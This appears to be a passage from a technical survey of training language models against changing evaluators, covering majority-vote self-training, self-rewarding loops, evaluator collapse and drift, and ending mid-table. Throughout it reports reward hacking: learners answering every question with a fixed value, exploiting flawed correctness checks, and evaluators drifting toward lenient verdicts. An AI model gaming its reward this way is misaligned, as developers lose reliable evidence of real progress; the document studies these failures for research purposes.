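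Sampling noise is another obstacle. The theorem first assumes that each round uses the full distribution of answers. For finite samples, Perdomo and colleagues required εβ/γ to be below one half, and a number of samples per round that grows roughly as

(1/(εδ))^m

where δ is the distance from the stable point that the developer will accept and m is the number of dimensions in the data. With εδ = 0.1 and only ten dimensions, that is already ten billion samples, before constants. Text has far more than ten dimensions. Even with enough samples, the loop reaches only a neighbourhood of the stable point.

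Real runs are also short. At a gain of 0.9, an error takes 44 rounds to shrink a hundredfold. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds, which at that gain would remove about a third of the error. Divergence can also be hard to notice in a short run. At a gain of 1.08, four rounds increase an error by only 36%, which a developer might mistake for noise.

The theorem also assumes that the same evaluator always leads to the same distribution of answers. This is roughly true if the learner restarts from its original weights each round, but not if it continues from its previous weights, because its answers then also depend on every earlier evaluator.

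According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any of the three conditions fails. A language-model loop may still converge in that case, but its developers can't calculate the gain in advance. They have to estimate it from the loop itself, for example by checking whether the evaluator's preference for long answers grows from round to round.

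### Language models trained against an opponent

Opposed loops appeal to developers because the training needs only examples of good answers, not scores or rankings. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) used one to train a learner on the text of a stronger model, GPT-5-Chat. The evaluator learned to tell the learner's responses from GPT-5-Chat's, and its score was the learner's reward. A 14-billion-parameter learner became comparable to GPT-5-Chat on an automatically scored chat benchmark.

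This score measures how the learner currently differs from its teacher, and it changes as the learner does. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, showed that a perfect evaluator of this kind would give each answer the score

log(teacher's probability of the answer ÷ learner's probability of the answer)

plus a constant for each prompt, which GRPO cancels. An answer that the learner has recently stopped giving therefore scores highly, which encourages it to come back. If the learner matched the teacher exactly, every answer would have the same score and the learner would have nothing left to learn. *GLARE* (2026), which applies a similar loop to forecasting social dynamics, warns against reading the score as a calibrated measure of quality that is independent of the learner. A rising score during training is therefore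 poor evidence of progress.

Ma and colleagues steadied the evaluator by drawing half of each of its training batches from a pool of recent comparisons between the teacher's answers and the learner's. The other half used new answers, and the learner still trained only on new answers. In their example, the teacher gives answer type A 80% of the time and type B 20%, while the learner currently does the reverse. An evaluator trained only on new answers would score A 2.77 points above B. If the pool holds equal numbers of A and B, the gap falls to 2.01, so the evaluator reacts less sharply to the learner's latest change.

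A memory can also bias the scores. Suppose the learner has overshot and now gives type A 90% of the time, while the pool still holds equal numbers of A and B. On new answers alone, B would score 0.81 points higher, which is the correction the learner needs. With the pool, A still scores 0.54 points higher, so the overshoot continues until the pool catches up. Ma and colleagues show that the pool makes the scores more accurate only if it removes more random error than it adds bias.

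In experiments with Qwen and Llama learners of 7 and 8 billion parameters, the pool helped slightly. With the same amount of compute for the evaluator, it improved average results on four chat benchmarks, judged by three language models, by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points over training on new answers alone. The number of times the evaluator's accuracy on new answers fell below chance dropped from six to one. Accuracy below chance means that the evaluator ranks the learner's answers above the teacher's more often than not.

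#### A critic that can call a tie

Storing past answers mattered more in a harder setting. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) trained models to reason from expert answers alone. The same weights serve as both the learner and the evaluator, or critic. The learner reasons and writes an answer. The critic is given that answer and an expert's, reasons about the pair, and either picks out the expert's or declares a tie. Half of the critic's comparisons use new answers, and half use answers from a store of all past ones.

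In the mathematics runs, the critic earns 1 for picking the expert's answer, 0.55 for calling a tie and 0 for picking the learner's answer. If it can't tell the answers apart, guessing earns 0.5 on average, so calling a tie is better. The learner earns 1 if the critic picks its answer and 0.6 for a tie. When every answer to a question ends in a tie, all the rewards are equal and the learner stops changing. The tie reward acts like damping in the game xy, because it rewards the critic for returning to neutral once the answers match. About 150 steps into training, the critic called a tie in around 70% of its verdicts.

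The researchers tested each part by removing it and retraining a model with 1.5 billion parameters on DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems.

| Part removed | Accuracy | What happened during training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | Both roles' rewards stayed stable |
| Side-by-side comparison | 36.9% | The learner's reward fluctuated much more |
| The critic's reasoning | 35.9% | The critic always called a tie |
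| The store of past answers | 35.4% | After about 300 steps the critic's reward swung widely, and then it always called a tie |

Cai and colleagues concluded that, without the store, the learner was cycling through tricks that the critic had forgotten. This is the same circling as in the game xy, but in a real language model, and it ended in collapse, with accuracy no better than the 35.7% that the model reached by copying expert answers. Removing the tie option lowered accuracy to 38.6%, and using separate models for the two roles lowered it to 39.4%. These smaller drops are uncertain because each figure has a standard error of about 1.9 points.

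On DeepMath, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the full method, which uses no answer key, reached 57.5%. The best alternative without a key reached 49.3%, and reinforcement learning with a key reached 66.2%. Each training step took 15% to 32% longer than a step with an answer key, and on a simpler arithmetic task the method also needed more steps.

Training on poetry was less stable. Even with the store and the tie option, both roles' rewards oscillated, and so did the score on held-out prompts, although it trended upwards. The researchers couldn't say whether this was harmful instability or a sign that many styles are equally good. They also chose the checkpoint with the best validation score from every run, so the results don't show how much worse the model performed at low points in the cycle. With GPT-5 as judge, the chosen 7-billion-parameter model's poems beat the experts' poems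 in 25% of comparisons, up from 5.9% for a model trained to copy expert answers.

#### Limiting what the opponent can do

An opponent can also do less damage if it controls less of the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, multiplied the evaluator's score by a correctness check:

reward = (1 if the answer passes the check, otherwise 0) × (evaluator's probability that a human wrote it)

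The evaluator's probability lies between 0 and 1, so shifts in its preferences can reorder the passing answers but can never give a failed answer a higher reward than a passing one. The researchers also restricted the evaluator's input. For bug fixes it gets the problem and the code but not the learner's reasoning, and for stories it gets a compressed description. With the full text, it might rely on a superficial difference such as formatting, and the learner would then be trained to produce that difference.

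On a bug-fixing task, accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, about as high as with the correctness check alone. The fixes stayed as small as human ones, whereas the learner trained on the check alone tended to rewrite whole programs. With the evaluator's score as the only reward, the learner made small edits but didn't become more accurate, because the evaluator had learned what human fixes look like but not whether they work. Cai and colleagues' critic did raise accuracy in mathematics, but it reasoned before giving its verdict, and nearly half of the gain disappeared without that reasoning. The bug-fixing evaluator was a classifier that gave its verdict directly.

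Damani and colleagues also tested a number puzzle whose correctness check had a deliberate flaw. When trained on the check alone, the learner came to exploit the flaw. With the evaluator added, true accuracy rose from 20% to 60% and the learner rarely exploited the flaw, because answers that did so didn't resemble the human-style examples.

A learner can improve even when it is trained to fool an opponent that never changes. In *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026), a learner with 1.5 billion parameters was rewarded when DeepSeek V4 Flash, with its weights frozen, mistook the learner's answers for its own. Accuracy rose by 5.4 to 13.0 percentage points across commonsense questions, mathematics, programming and database queries, although training didn't use the correct answers. A frozen opponent doesn't adapt to the learner, which removes the cause of the circling in the game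 xy. These runs were short, with two passes over 1,000 questions, and the most accurate checkpoint often came before the last one.

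## When learner and evaluator agree on a wrong answer

Most of those opponents had good answers from a person or a stronger model to compare with the learner's. A developer without such answers can still build an evaluator from the learner itself, most simply by majority vote. The learner answers the same question many times, and each answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 if it doesn't. This is a live evaluator, because each update to the learner changes the next vote. A model's most common answer is usually right more often than a single answer is, and the method relies on this.

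Suppose the learner gives one wrong answer to a question 45% of the time, the right answer 35% of the time, and other answers the remaining 20%. Each round of training multiplies the probability of the most common answer by e (about 2.72), then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 100%.

| Round | Leading wrong answer | Right answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 45% | 35% | 20% |
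| 1 | 69% | 20% | 11% |
| 2 | 86% | 9% | 5% |
| 3 | 94% | 4% | 2% |

The average reward climbs from 0.45 to 0.94 while accuracy falls from 35% to 4%, because the vote strengthens whichever answer is ahead. By the same arithmetic, accuracy would have risen to 94% if the right answer had started at 45%.

A KL penalty with β = 1 would produce the factor e if developers reset the reference model every round. With a fixed reference model, the wrong answer's probability would stop rising at 69%. But the general factor is e^(1/β), and experiments with majority votes often use β = 0.001 or no penalty at all, so in practice the penalty hardly limits the vote's effect.

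Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) state the general case as a proposition in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*. If training rewards only the most common of the sampled answers, the probability of the learner's most likely answer converges to 1, and if that answer is wrong, the result is reward hacking. In their proof, only the most likely answer earns a reward, so no update lowers its log-probability. Because the log-probability also can't rise above zero, it must converge.

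The proof has two gaps. First, a sequence can keep rising towards a ceiling without reaching it. For example, the sequence 0.5, 0.6, 0.65, 0.675 and so on, where each step is half the size of the last, never passes 0.7. Second, the proof assumes that the most likely answer wins every vote. In the example above, the right answer would win about a quarter of votes among 32 samples, and the updates from those votes would strengthen it. The proposition is still a good guide to the usual direction of training on a single question.

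If this happened on every question, the damage would be limited. The learner would settle on its most common initial answer to each question, so its accuracy would rise to that of its initial majority votes and stay there. Experiments have produced both better and worse results than that, because training on one question changes the weights used to answer all the others.

### One answer for every question

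In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on majority votes alone. At each step, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 16 problems. The researchers used three training sets: 12,000 problems from the MATH collection, 919 from past AIME competitions, and 17,398 from DAPO, a harder collection drawn mostly from a competition-training website. They measured accuracy on three other sets of competition problems.

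At its best, the model was about twice as accurate as before training, whichever set it trained on. With the MATH and AIME problems, it matched the peak accuracy of a model trained on the correct answers. With DAPO, it kept pace with that model at first, but peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about three-quarters of that model's final accuracy and then got much worse. Accuracy fell similarly when the model trained on MATH for more than two passes through the data.

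The fall coincided with a sudden jump in both the majority-vote reward and the KL divergence from the original model. By step 1,200, the learner was answering every problem with incoherent text followed by the final answer 1. In the failure shown in the table, the learner settles on a separate answer for each question and keeps whatever it had right. This learner instead gave the same answer to every question, including the ones it used to solve, which guaranteed agreement. Shafayat and colleagues point out that such a learner earns the highest possible reward, so nothing in the objective discourages this behaviour.

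The milder failure also appeared in their experiments. When they trained the model on only the 30 problems of AIME 2024, it soon gave nearly the same answer every time it saw a given problem, and accuracy stayed high. Because the votes were unanimous, every advantage was zero and training effectively stopped. A large training set keeps supplying problems with split votes, and each such problem rewards the learner for finding a more general way to make its own answers agree.

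Hard problems seem to make that shortcut more attractive. When trained on only the easiest third of DAPO, the model didn't collapse in three passes through the data, and it reached about the same accuracy as a model trained on the full set with correct answers. Selecting the easy problems didn't require an answer key, because the majority answer's share of the votes served as a measure of difficulty. However, the reward on these problems soon settled at around 0.9, so the learner may have avoided the shortcut only because it had little left to gain. A larger Qwen model, with 14 billion parameters, also collapsed on the full set but not on the easy third.

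In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found the same shortcut in science questions. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. At step 846, one question asked for a sugar solution of a given strength. The model correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. Another question asked for the top speed of a wheel turning against friction, and the model derived the correct formula but again answered 0. Both answers received the full reward of 1.0 because every sampled answer was 0.

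So the learner could still do the science, and its working contained the right result. The vote compares only final answers, so it couldn't detect that the working contradicted the answer. Shafayat and colleagues' model, by contrast, had stopped producing any usable working.

How soon a model fails depends heavily on its earlier training. Among the models Rahman and colleagues tested, only a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with extra mathematical training improved steadily under majority voting. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model got worse at mathematics while its reward rose. The researchers then fine-tuned the base version of that Llama model on 43,500 mathematics problems with full written reasoning before starting reinforcement learning. Majority voting now improved the model, and improved it more if it had also been trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Fine-tuning on the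 same problems with only the final solutions didn't help. The researchers attribute the difference to how often a model's reasoning supports its answer, since a model that reaches answers by reasoning has more to lose by switching to a fixed one.

### Why wrong votes often do little harm

The early gains in these experiments are harder to explain than the collapse. Training on majority votes can correct a wrong majority. The one-question account predicts that this should never happen, because a vote adds no information about a question beyond what the learner's own answers already contain. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on majority votes and tested it on 134 hard problems that weren't in its training batches. The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 steps, the majority answer was right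 on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance differences between samples would produce. Only 4.4% of the majorities that had been right became wrong.

Their explanation is that a question has very little influence on its own answer. Each update adds up the changes from a batch of questions, here 256, and applies the total to the shared weights. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the learner's answer to it. In the first training batch, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer, but the combined update still raised the expected accuracy on 82% of them because the other questions' contributions outweighed the effect of the wrong label.

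Whether this works depends on how the errors add up. Correct labels tend to push the weights in a partly shared direction, since careful algebra helps with many problems. If wrong labels push in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel. Wilson and colleagues express this with the average alignment between two questions' pushes, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Call this alignment c for the correct updates and d for the errors, and let w be the share of the B questions in a batch whose majority is wrong. If all the pushes are equally strong, the size of the sideways error relative to the correct update is

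√( w × (1 + (wB − 1)d) ÷ (1 + (B − 1)c) )

With invented but plausible values of w = 0.3 and c = 0.02, the formula gives these relative errors:

| Questions in the batch | Unrelated errors (d = 0) | Errors with a shared direction (d = 0.04) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| 2,560 | 0.08 | 0.43 |

A larger batch removes most of the unrelated errors but almost none of the shared ones, so the kind of error matters more than the number.

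Wilson and colleagues tested this by scoring the same answers from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model in several ways and comparing each resulting update with the update from correct labels. An agreement of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction. The researchers corrected for sampling noise, so estimates can slightly exceed 1.

| Source of the reward | Answers given the wrong reward | Agreement with the correct update |
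|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Correct labels, some flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Correct labels, some flipped according to length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| A ready-made reward model | Not applicable | 0.982 |
| Answer length alone | Not applicable | −0.415 |

The second and third rows have equal error rates. In the third, the researchers marked the longest correct answers as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right, so every error favored shorter answers. When they flipped 31% of the labels this way, the update pointed slightly away from the correct update.

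Rahman and colleagues found results consistent with this when they replaced the correct answer to some training questions with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong. But Llama models got worse when 50% were wrong, so errors that differ from question to question can still harm some learners.

Wilson and colleagues' agreement figures describe single updates, and their training runs were short. By step 20, the model trained on majority votes was already behind the one trained on correct labels. On the MATH-500 benchmark, the accuracy of a majority vote among 64 answers had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote training and to 84.5% with correct labels. Single-answer accuracy had risen by 23.7 percentage points with majority-vote training and 26.2 with correct labels. Majority-vote training had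 therefore mainly taught the learner to give on its first attempt the answer it previously would have reached by voting.

There were also early signs of trouble. The gap between the majority-vote reward and true accuracy grew from 0.09 to 0.15 in this run but barely changed in the other. Over nine consecutive steps, the errors added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. The learner's answers became much more random after step 15, and the analysis stops there.

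The same mechanism may explain the later collapse, which Wilson and colleagues didn't study. At first, the wrong majority answer varies by question, such as 31 on one and 55 on another. Once the learner starts answering 0 to many questions, those errors all push the same way, and no batch is large enough to average them out. An error confined to one question may feed back only weakly, giving it a low loop gain, but an error that spans questions feeds back through the whole batch.

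The two studies differ on where the votes should come from. Shafayat and colleagues collected votes from the original model before training and used them as fixed labels, which made training much more stable with comparable accuracy. Wilson and colleagues found that votes from the original model, though nearly as accurate as fresh ones, delivered far less of the correct update. Both findings can be true, because fresh votes may give better updates early on, while old votes can't reward a shortcut that the learner discovers later.

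Developers can also keep fresh votes but screen them. *CoVerRL* (2026) trains a verifier to filter the majority's answers. Suppose that 70% of the majority answers are right, and that a verifier accepts 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, it accepts 63 right and 12 wrong and discards the other 25, so the share of correct labels rises to 84%. By Wilson and colleagues' reasoning, this helps only if the 12 accepted errors are unrelated. A verifier that accepts any wrong answer with tidy working could leave fewer errors, but ones that push the learner in a common direction. And if the verifier learns from the votes, a unanimous vote for 0 will train it to accept 0 as correct.

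### Models that score their own text

Voting works only for short answers that either match or don't. For essays, advice and conversation, a model can judge its own answers in writing, as Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding model did. Shared errors are more likely with this method, because a bias toward long or confident answers applies to every prompt. The average length of that model's answers more than doubled over two rounds of training on its own scores. Some of the extra length may have been useful, but we can't tell how much from the scores.

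Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, had the same model answer, judge its answers, and, in an added third role, compare pairs of its own judgments to produce training data for judging. They had to favour shorter answers among those with similar scores to stop answers from getting longer. As training went on, more and more answers also scored close to the maximum of five, which made further improvements hard to detect. The third role gave the model practice at judging but added no information from outside the loop.

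*CREAM* (2024) reports that the gains from self-rewarding can fade after a few rounds in models with about 7 billion parameters, and suggests that bias builds up in the scores. Its method has the current model and the previous round's model rank the same answers, then trains less strongly on preferences where the two rankings disagree. This reduces the influence of judgments that change from round to round, but it can't detect a bias that both versions share, such as a constant preference for long answers, because their rankings then agree.

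#### Self-preference

Self-preference is an evaluator's tendency to rate its own writing above equally good writing from elsewhere. It distorts comparisons between different models, but GRPO cancels any bonus that all the learner's answers share equally, so in training self-preference does harm only when it is uneven. If the evaluator favours the phrasing and reasoning most typical of the learner, typical answers gain an advantage over unusual ones whether or not they are right. Training then makes typical answers more common, which makes them even more familiar to an evaluator that is updated along with the learner.

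The self-certainty reward isolates this effect. It measures how far the learner's probabilities for each next word are from an even spread, with no judgment or vote involved, so text the learner is more sure of gets a higher reward. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, this reward led to collapse in every setting. Even the mathematical Qwen model that had been stable under majority voting collapsed after about 200 steps.

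Wilson and colleagues' measurements suggest why training on self-certainty can go wrong. After they corrected for answer length, the update from self-certainty had an agreement of 0.94 to 0.97 with the correct update on Qwen models, but only 0.76 to 0.79 on two Llama models tuned to follow instructions. A preference for confident answers is the same on every question, so its errors don't cancel. Even when agreement is 0.97, the remaining error can point the same way at every step and build up over hundreds of steps.

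An evaluator that is a separate model isn't directly tied to the learner's weights, but it may still share the learner's preferences. In Liu and colleagues' study, the self-approving refusals fooled two evaluators that were both separate from the learner.

### What a guarantee of improvement has to assume

Zhang and colleagues proposed a reward that looks at the learner's working as well as its final answer, and they gave conditions under which training on it should succeed. Their method, CoVo, splits each solution into steps. After each step, it checks which of the final answers sampled for that question the learner now considers likeliest. Two numbers summarise the result:

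- Consistency is the share of steps after which the solution's own final answer is the likeliest.
- Volatility is how far into the solution the last exception comes, as a fraction of its length.

Suppose a solution has ten steps and ends in 56. If 56 is the most likely answer after eight of the steps, consistency is 0.8. If the later of the other two steps comes a third of the way through, volatility is about 0.3. The reward rises with consistency and falls with volatility, averaged over all the solutions that reach the same answer, and there is a smaller bonus for unusual reasoning. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, correct answers had an average consistency of 0.82 and incorrect ones 0.24.

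In Zhang and colleagues' runs, this reward continued to identify correct answers more reliably than majority voting as training went on, but the final accuracy hardly differed. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 68.2% on MATH-500 with CoVo, 67.8% with majority voting and 67.4% with GRPO on correct labels. The gap between the first two is two problems out of 500. These runs made only one pass through the data, so they may have ended before the differences in stability had much effect.

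Zhang and colleagues' convergence theorem says that the learner's true accuracy will rise by a chosen amount within a time at most proportional to

1 ÷ (starting probability of the right answer)

so an answer that starts at 1% may take ten times as long as one that starts at 10%. The theorem has three premises.

1. The reward ranks the right answer above all the others.
2. The reward rarely overrates wrong answers. More precisely, the wrong answers that score above average must have a very small combined probability at the start.
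3. The KL penalty is small enough not to hold the learner back.

The collapses described above violate the first premise. In the opening example, the vote ranks a wrong answer highest, and in the sucrose question it gives full marks to the answer 0. Once the evaluator's top-ranked answer is wrong, the theorem guarantees nothing, and the third premise removes one of the few things that would slow the damage.

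The second premise is stricter than it sounds. If there is one right answer with a starting probability of p, the bound in the proof allows overrated wrong answers a combined probability of at most

p²(1 − p)² ÷ 4

which is 1.3% for p = 0.35. Its largest possible value, at p = 0.5, is 1.6%. The other factors in the proof only lower the limit. Few real evaluators are that accurate on questions the learner finds hard, so the theorem explains why a nearly perfect evaluator is enough, but not why an ordinary one often works.

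The proof also relies on an unlisted condition, that the reward for an answer stays fixed throughout training. CoVo calculates the reward from the learner's current probabilities, so training can make the first two premises false even if they hold at the start. CoVo also compares only the final answers that the learner gives. While some of the sucrose solutions still end in 68.4 grams, it can detect that the working in the others leads to 68.4 and not to 0. When every solution ends in 0, CoVo has no other answer to compare them with, and each solution has a consistency of 1.

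## How an evaluator collapses or drifts, and how to measure it

When every solution to the sucrose question ended in 0, the learner had collapsed onto one answer. An evaluator can collapse onto one verdict in much the same way, even if all its training labels are correct.

### When a constant verdict pays best

If 90% of the learner's answers are wrong, an evaluator that always returns "wrong" is 90% accurate. An evaluator that has begun to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, accepting 60% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, is only 78% accurate. Training on accuracy therefore favours the evaluator that always returns "wrong".

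*Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses a measure that avoids this problem:

J = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

In the paper's model of GRPO with right-or-wrong verdicts, the learner's accuracy rises if J is positive, falls if J is negative, and changes only by chance if J is zero.

| Evaluator | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
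| Always "wrong" | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Partly able to tell | 78% | 60% | 20% | 0.4 |
| Always "right" | 10% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The model treats all wrong answers alike, so a positive J doesn't rule out reward hacking. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect verifiers, random errors mostly slow learning, while errors the learner can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse.

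### The collapse in RL Tango

*RL Tango* used Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the learner and the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, which is weaker at mathematics, as the evaluator. The evaluator trained alone for 40 steps, then received one update for every three of the learner's.

The learner writes five solutions to each problem. A rule gives each solution 1 if its final answer matches the answer key and 0 otherwise, and each of its K steps earns +1/K or −1/K depending on the evaluator's mark. GRPO normalises the answer rewards and the step rewards separately, and a weight α combines them:

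advantage = (1 − α) × answer advantage + α × step advantage

With GRPO, α starts at 0.1 and decays to 0.001, which limits the learner's opportunity to hack the step marks late in training. The rule-based reward keeps at least 90% of the weight throughout. The evaluator earns a reward for a correct overall verdict and a smaller bonus for correct formatting.

When the evaluator marks each step, its early collapse to a constant "incorrect" can be worse than uninformative, because it can teach the learner to write more steps whatever the answer. If one solution has two steps and another has eight, and the evaluator marks every step incorrect, each step earns −0.5 in the short solution and −0.125 in the long one. GRPO normalises all ten marks together and then, for each token, adds up the marks that follow it. The resulting step advantage is +4 at the start of the long solution and −4 at the start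 of the short one.

To fix the collapse, the researchers weighted each solution in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of solutions in its class, right or wrong, and used a moving average to smooth the weights between batches. If 90% of solutions are wrong, each right one counts three times as much as each wrong one. Wrong solutions then carry 75% of the total weight, so an evaluator that always answers "incorrect" scores about 75% instead of 90%. The partly able evaluator in the table would also score 75%. Weights without the square root would have lowered the constant verdict's score to 50%, so this is a fairly mild correction, and the 40 steps of separate training may have helped it to work. The weights also adapt as the model improves. Once most solutions are right, an evaluator could score well by accepting everything, so each wrong solution then counts for more than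 each right one.

*CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains its verifier on equal numbers of judgments about two answers to each question: the majority answer, which is labelled correct, and the rarest answer, which is labelled incorrect. A verifier that always gives the same verdict then matches only half the labels. The labels can still be wrong, because they come from a vote.

*RL Tango* improved average accuracy on five competition mathematics benchmarks by 25.5% in relative terms across three reinforcement learning algorithms. With GRPO, the average rose from 37.0% to 46.1%. The comparison models had the same rule-based reward, so the gain comes from adding the evaluator. Some of the benchmarks are very small, and the increase from 10% to 20% on AIME 2025 is only three more problems out of 30.

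Extra computation doesn't explain the gain. *STRIDE* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports about 40 hours of training with the evaluator and 32 for GRPO alone. Training GRPO for the extra eight hours raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 74.6% to at most 75.2%, compared with 81.4% with the evaluator. But when an 8-billion-parameter Llama model served as both the trained model and the evaluator, the average across the five benchmarks was 33.5%, compared with 32.3% for GRPO alone. Averages varied by about two points between runs, so the evaluator may have made no difference on Llama.

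### Should step verdicts become rewards?

Zhang, Ma and colleagues object to how the learner uses the step marks. The evaluator's training checks only its overall verdict, so the marks may fit the real outcome poorly and then push the learner in the wrong direction. A number also doesn't show what went wrong, since a sign error and a skipped argument can both receive −1/K.

They tracked their own evaluator, which trains on outcomes in the same way, and used GPT-5 to check its comments. The evaluator located errors correctly 8% of the time at first and 68% later. *RL Tango* weights the step marks most heavily at the beginning, when they are probably least accurate.

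The remedy is to give the learner the comments as text and base every reward on the final answer. This is done only for problems where all the learner's attempts fail and the evaluator correctly rejects them. If the evaluator finds the first error in step 4, the learner restarts from each of the first four steps, with the comments up to that point in its prompt. It restarts from the earlier steps too in case the evaluator misplaced the error or didn't count an earlier poor choice as one. If a misleading comment makes every restart fail, the rewards are all equal and GRPO changes nothing. Only one update in thirteen uses these restarts.

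| Training method, with Qwen models | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rule-based reward only | 74.6% |
| RL Tango | 81.4% |
| Restarts from several steps, without comments | 79.1% |
| Restarts from several steps, with comments | 84.6% |
| The same, with step marks added as rewards | 82.6% |

Adding step marks to the full method lowered its score by two points, or ten problems out of 500. This supports the objection, but the harm looks modest, and the version with step marks still beat *RL Tango*. The two methods' evaluators improved almost identically during training, so the difference must come mostly from how the learner used their output. An evaluator that writes comments can still reach the right verdict through invented criticisms. Training the later model DeepSeekMath-V2 required addressing this problem.

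### Collapse towards "yes"

An evaluator can also collapse by becoming too lenient. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes a single model that both answers and judges, with its judgments used as the reward. The reward can rise because the answers improve or because the judgments become more lenient, and the training objective doesn't distinguish between the two. In the simplest version of this loop, the model came to answer "yes" to almost every item on its checklists. Its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell by about 19 points over 400 steps and ended well below where it had started.

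*V1* (2026) warns of a feedback loop in which the evaluator appears to succeed while the learner gets worse. If the evaluator trains on pairs of wrong answers, the learner may begin to produce empty or obviously wrong answers, which are very easy to judge and so earn the evaluator a high reward. To prevent this, the method trains the evaluator only on pairs that contain at least one correct solution.

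### Drift under unchanged wording

Drift is harder to notice than collapse because the evaluator's verdicts still vary and its instructions look the same. For example, an evaluator applying the criterion "the proof covers every case" might at first require an argument for each case, then several hundred training steps later accept a proof that only lists the cases.

Shan and Shao call this semantic drift and give three causes: the learner's answers change, the learner finds ways to satisfy a criterion's wording but not its intent, or the evaluator itself changes. Only a change in the evaluator can alter the score of an unchanged answer. In their most direct example, a system's criteria grew more specific during training, from requiring accuracy in general to stating the correct number. Because the wording changed, this is weak evidence for drift under fixed wording.

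They propose to measure drift on a fixed, varied set of answers:

drift = 1 − correlation between present scores and initial scores

If the measure uses a rank correlation, it is 0 when the evaluator still ranks the answers in the same order, about 1 when the new order is unrelated to the old one, and 2 when the order is reversed. A large enough rise would trigger new criteria or a human audit. Shan and Shao say nobody has yet validated the measure.

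It has a blind spot. In the example below, the evaluator scores each of five answers out of 10 and accepts those that score 6 or more.

| Answer | Initial score | After a uniform rise | After a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, right | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Q, wrong | 7 | 9 | 5 |
| R, right | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| S, wrong | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| T, wrong | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Drift | | 0 | 0.1 |
| Mean score | 6.0 | 8.0 | 5.4 |
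| Wrong answers accepted | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

After the uniform rise, the evaluator accepts everything, so its verdicts have collapsed, but the drift measure stays at 0 because the order hasn't changed. After the correction, the evaluator makes no mistakes, yet the measure rises to 0.1. A developer therefore also needs to track the mean score to detect the uniform rise, and the share of wrong answers accepted to tell whether a change did harm.

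GRPO cancels a uniform rise in raw scores. But if a pass mark first turns the scores into 1s and 0s, a rise that puts all five answers above the mark gives them the same reward, and the learner gets no signal.

The correlation is undefined when an evaluator gives every answer the same score, so it cannot measure total collapse. A generative evaluator's scores also vary between runs, which produces some apparent drift even when nothing has changed. Scoring the set twice with the initial evaluator shows how much of this drift to expect.

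### Rewards from different rounds

The average training reward is the most convenient number to watch, but when the evaluator changes, it no longer measures progress. Each round's average comes from new answers scored by a new evaluator. Suppose it rises from 0.50 to 0.62. A developer who has saved the earlier answers and the earlier evaluator can fill in the other two combinations:

| | Old evaluator | New evaluator |
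|---|---|---|
| Old answers | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| New answers | 0.49 | 0.62 |

Here the whole rise in score comes from the change in the evaluator, since both the old and new evaluators score the new answers slightly lower than the old ones. Even if both had scored the new answers higher, that would not prove an improvement, because the learner may have learned to exploit a weakness that both evaluators share.

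In *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play*, Sarr (2026) built a loop small enough to measure without sampling error. The learner could produce only 4,096 sequences, each with a fixed true quality that the evaluator couldn't see. In most of the five runs, true quality rose in the first round and then barely moved, while the evaluator's average score kept climbing. The rank correlation between the evaluator's scores and true quality ended at 0.45, compared with 0.72 for a frozen evaluator. The experiment shows that reward can rise while the learner stalls and the evaluator gets worse. However, the networks were tiny and involved no language, so the speed of the failure is weak evidence of how quickly real models would fail.

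The evaluator's own training score has the same problem if its test cases change. In one version of *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), which improves AI agents and their evaluators together, half of an evaluator's score is its accuracy on good reference items and a quarter is its accuracy on ordinary bad ones. The last quarter is the share it rejects from a pool of adversarial items that changes between rounds, so a new pool alone could shift the score by up to 0.25. The reference items never change, so results on them are comparable across rounds.

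### Which model got worse?

A falling reward is just as ambiguous. In *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write small software tools, each with a description of how to call it. A copy of the model served as the evaluator. It tried to answer test questions with each tool, and the share it answered correctly became a reward. In an early version of the system, the researchers updated this copy to the model's latest weights after step 5, and the reward collapsed immediately.

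| Step | Average reward from the evaluator | Tools that failed a structural check | Average reward for tools that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
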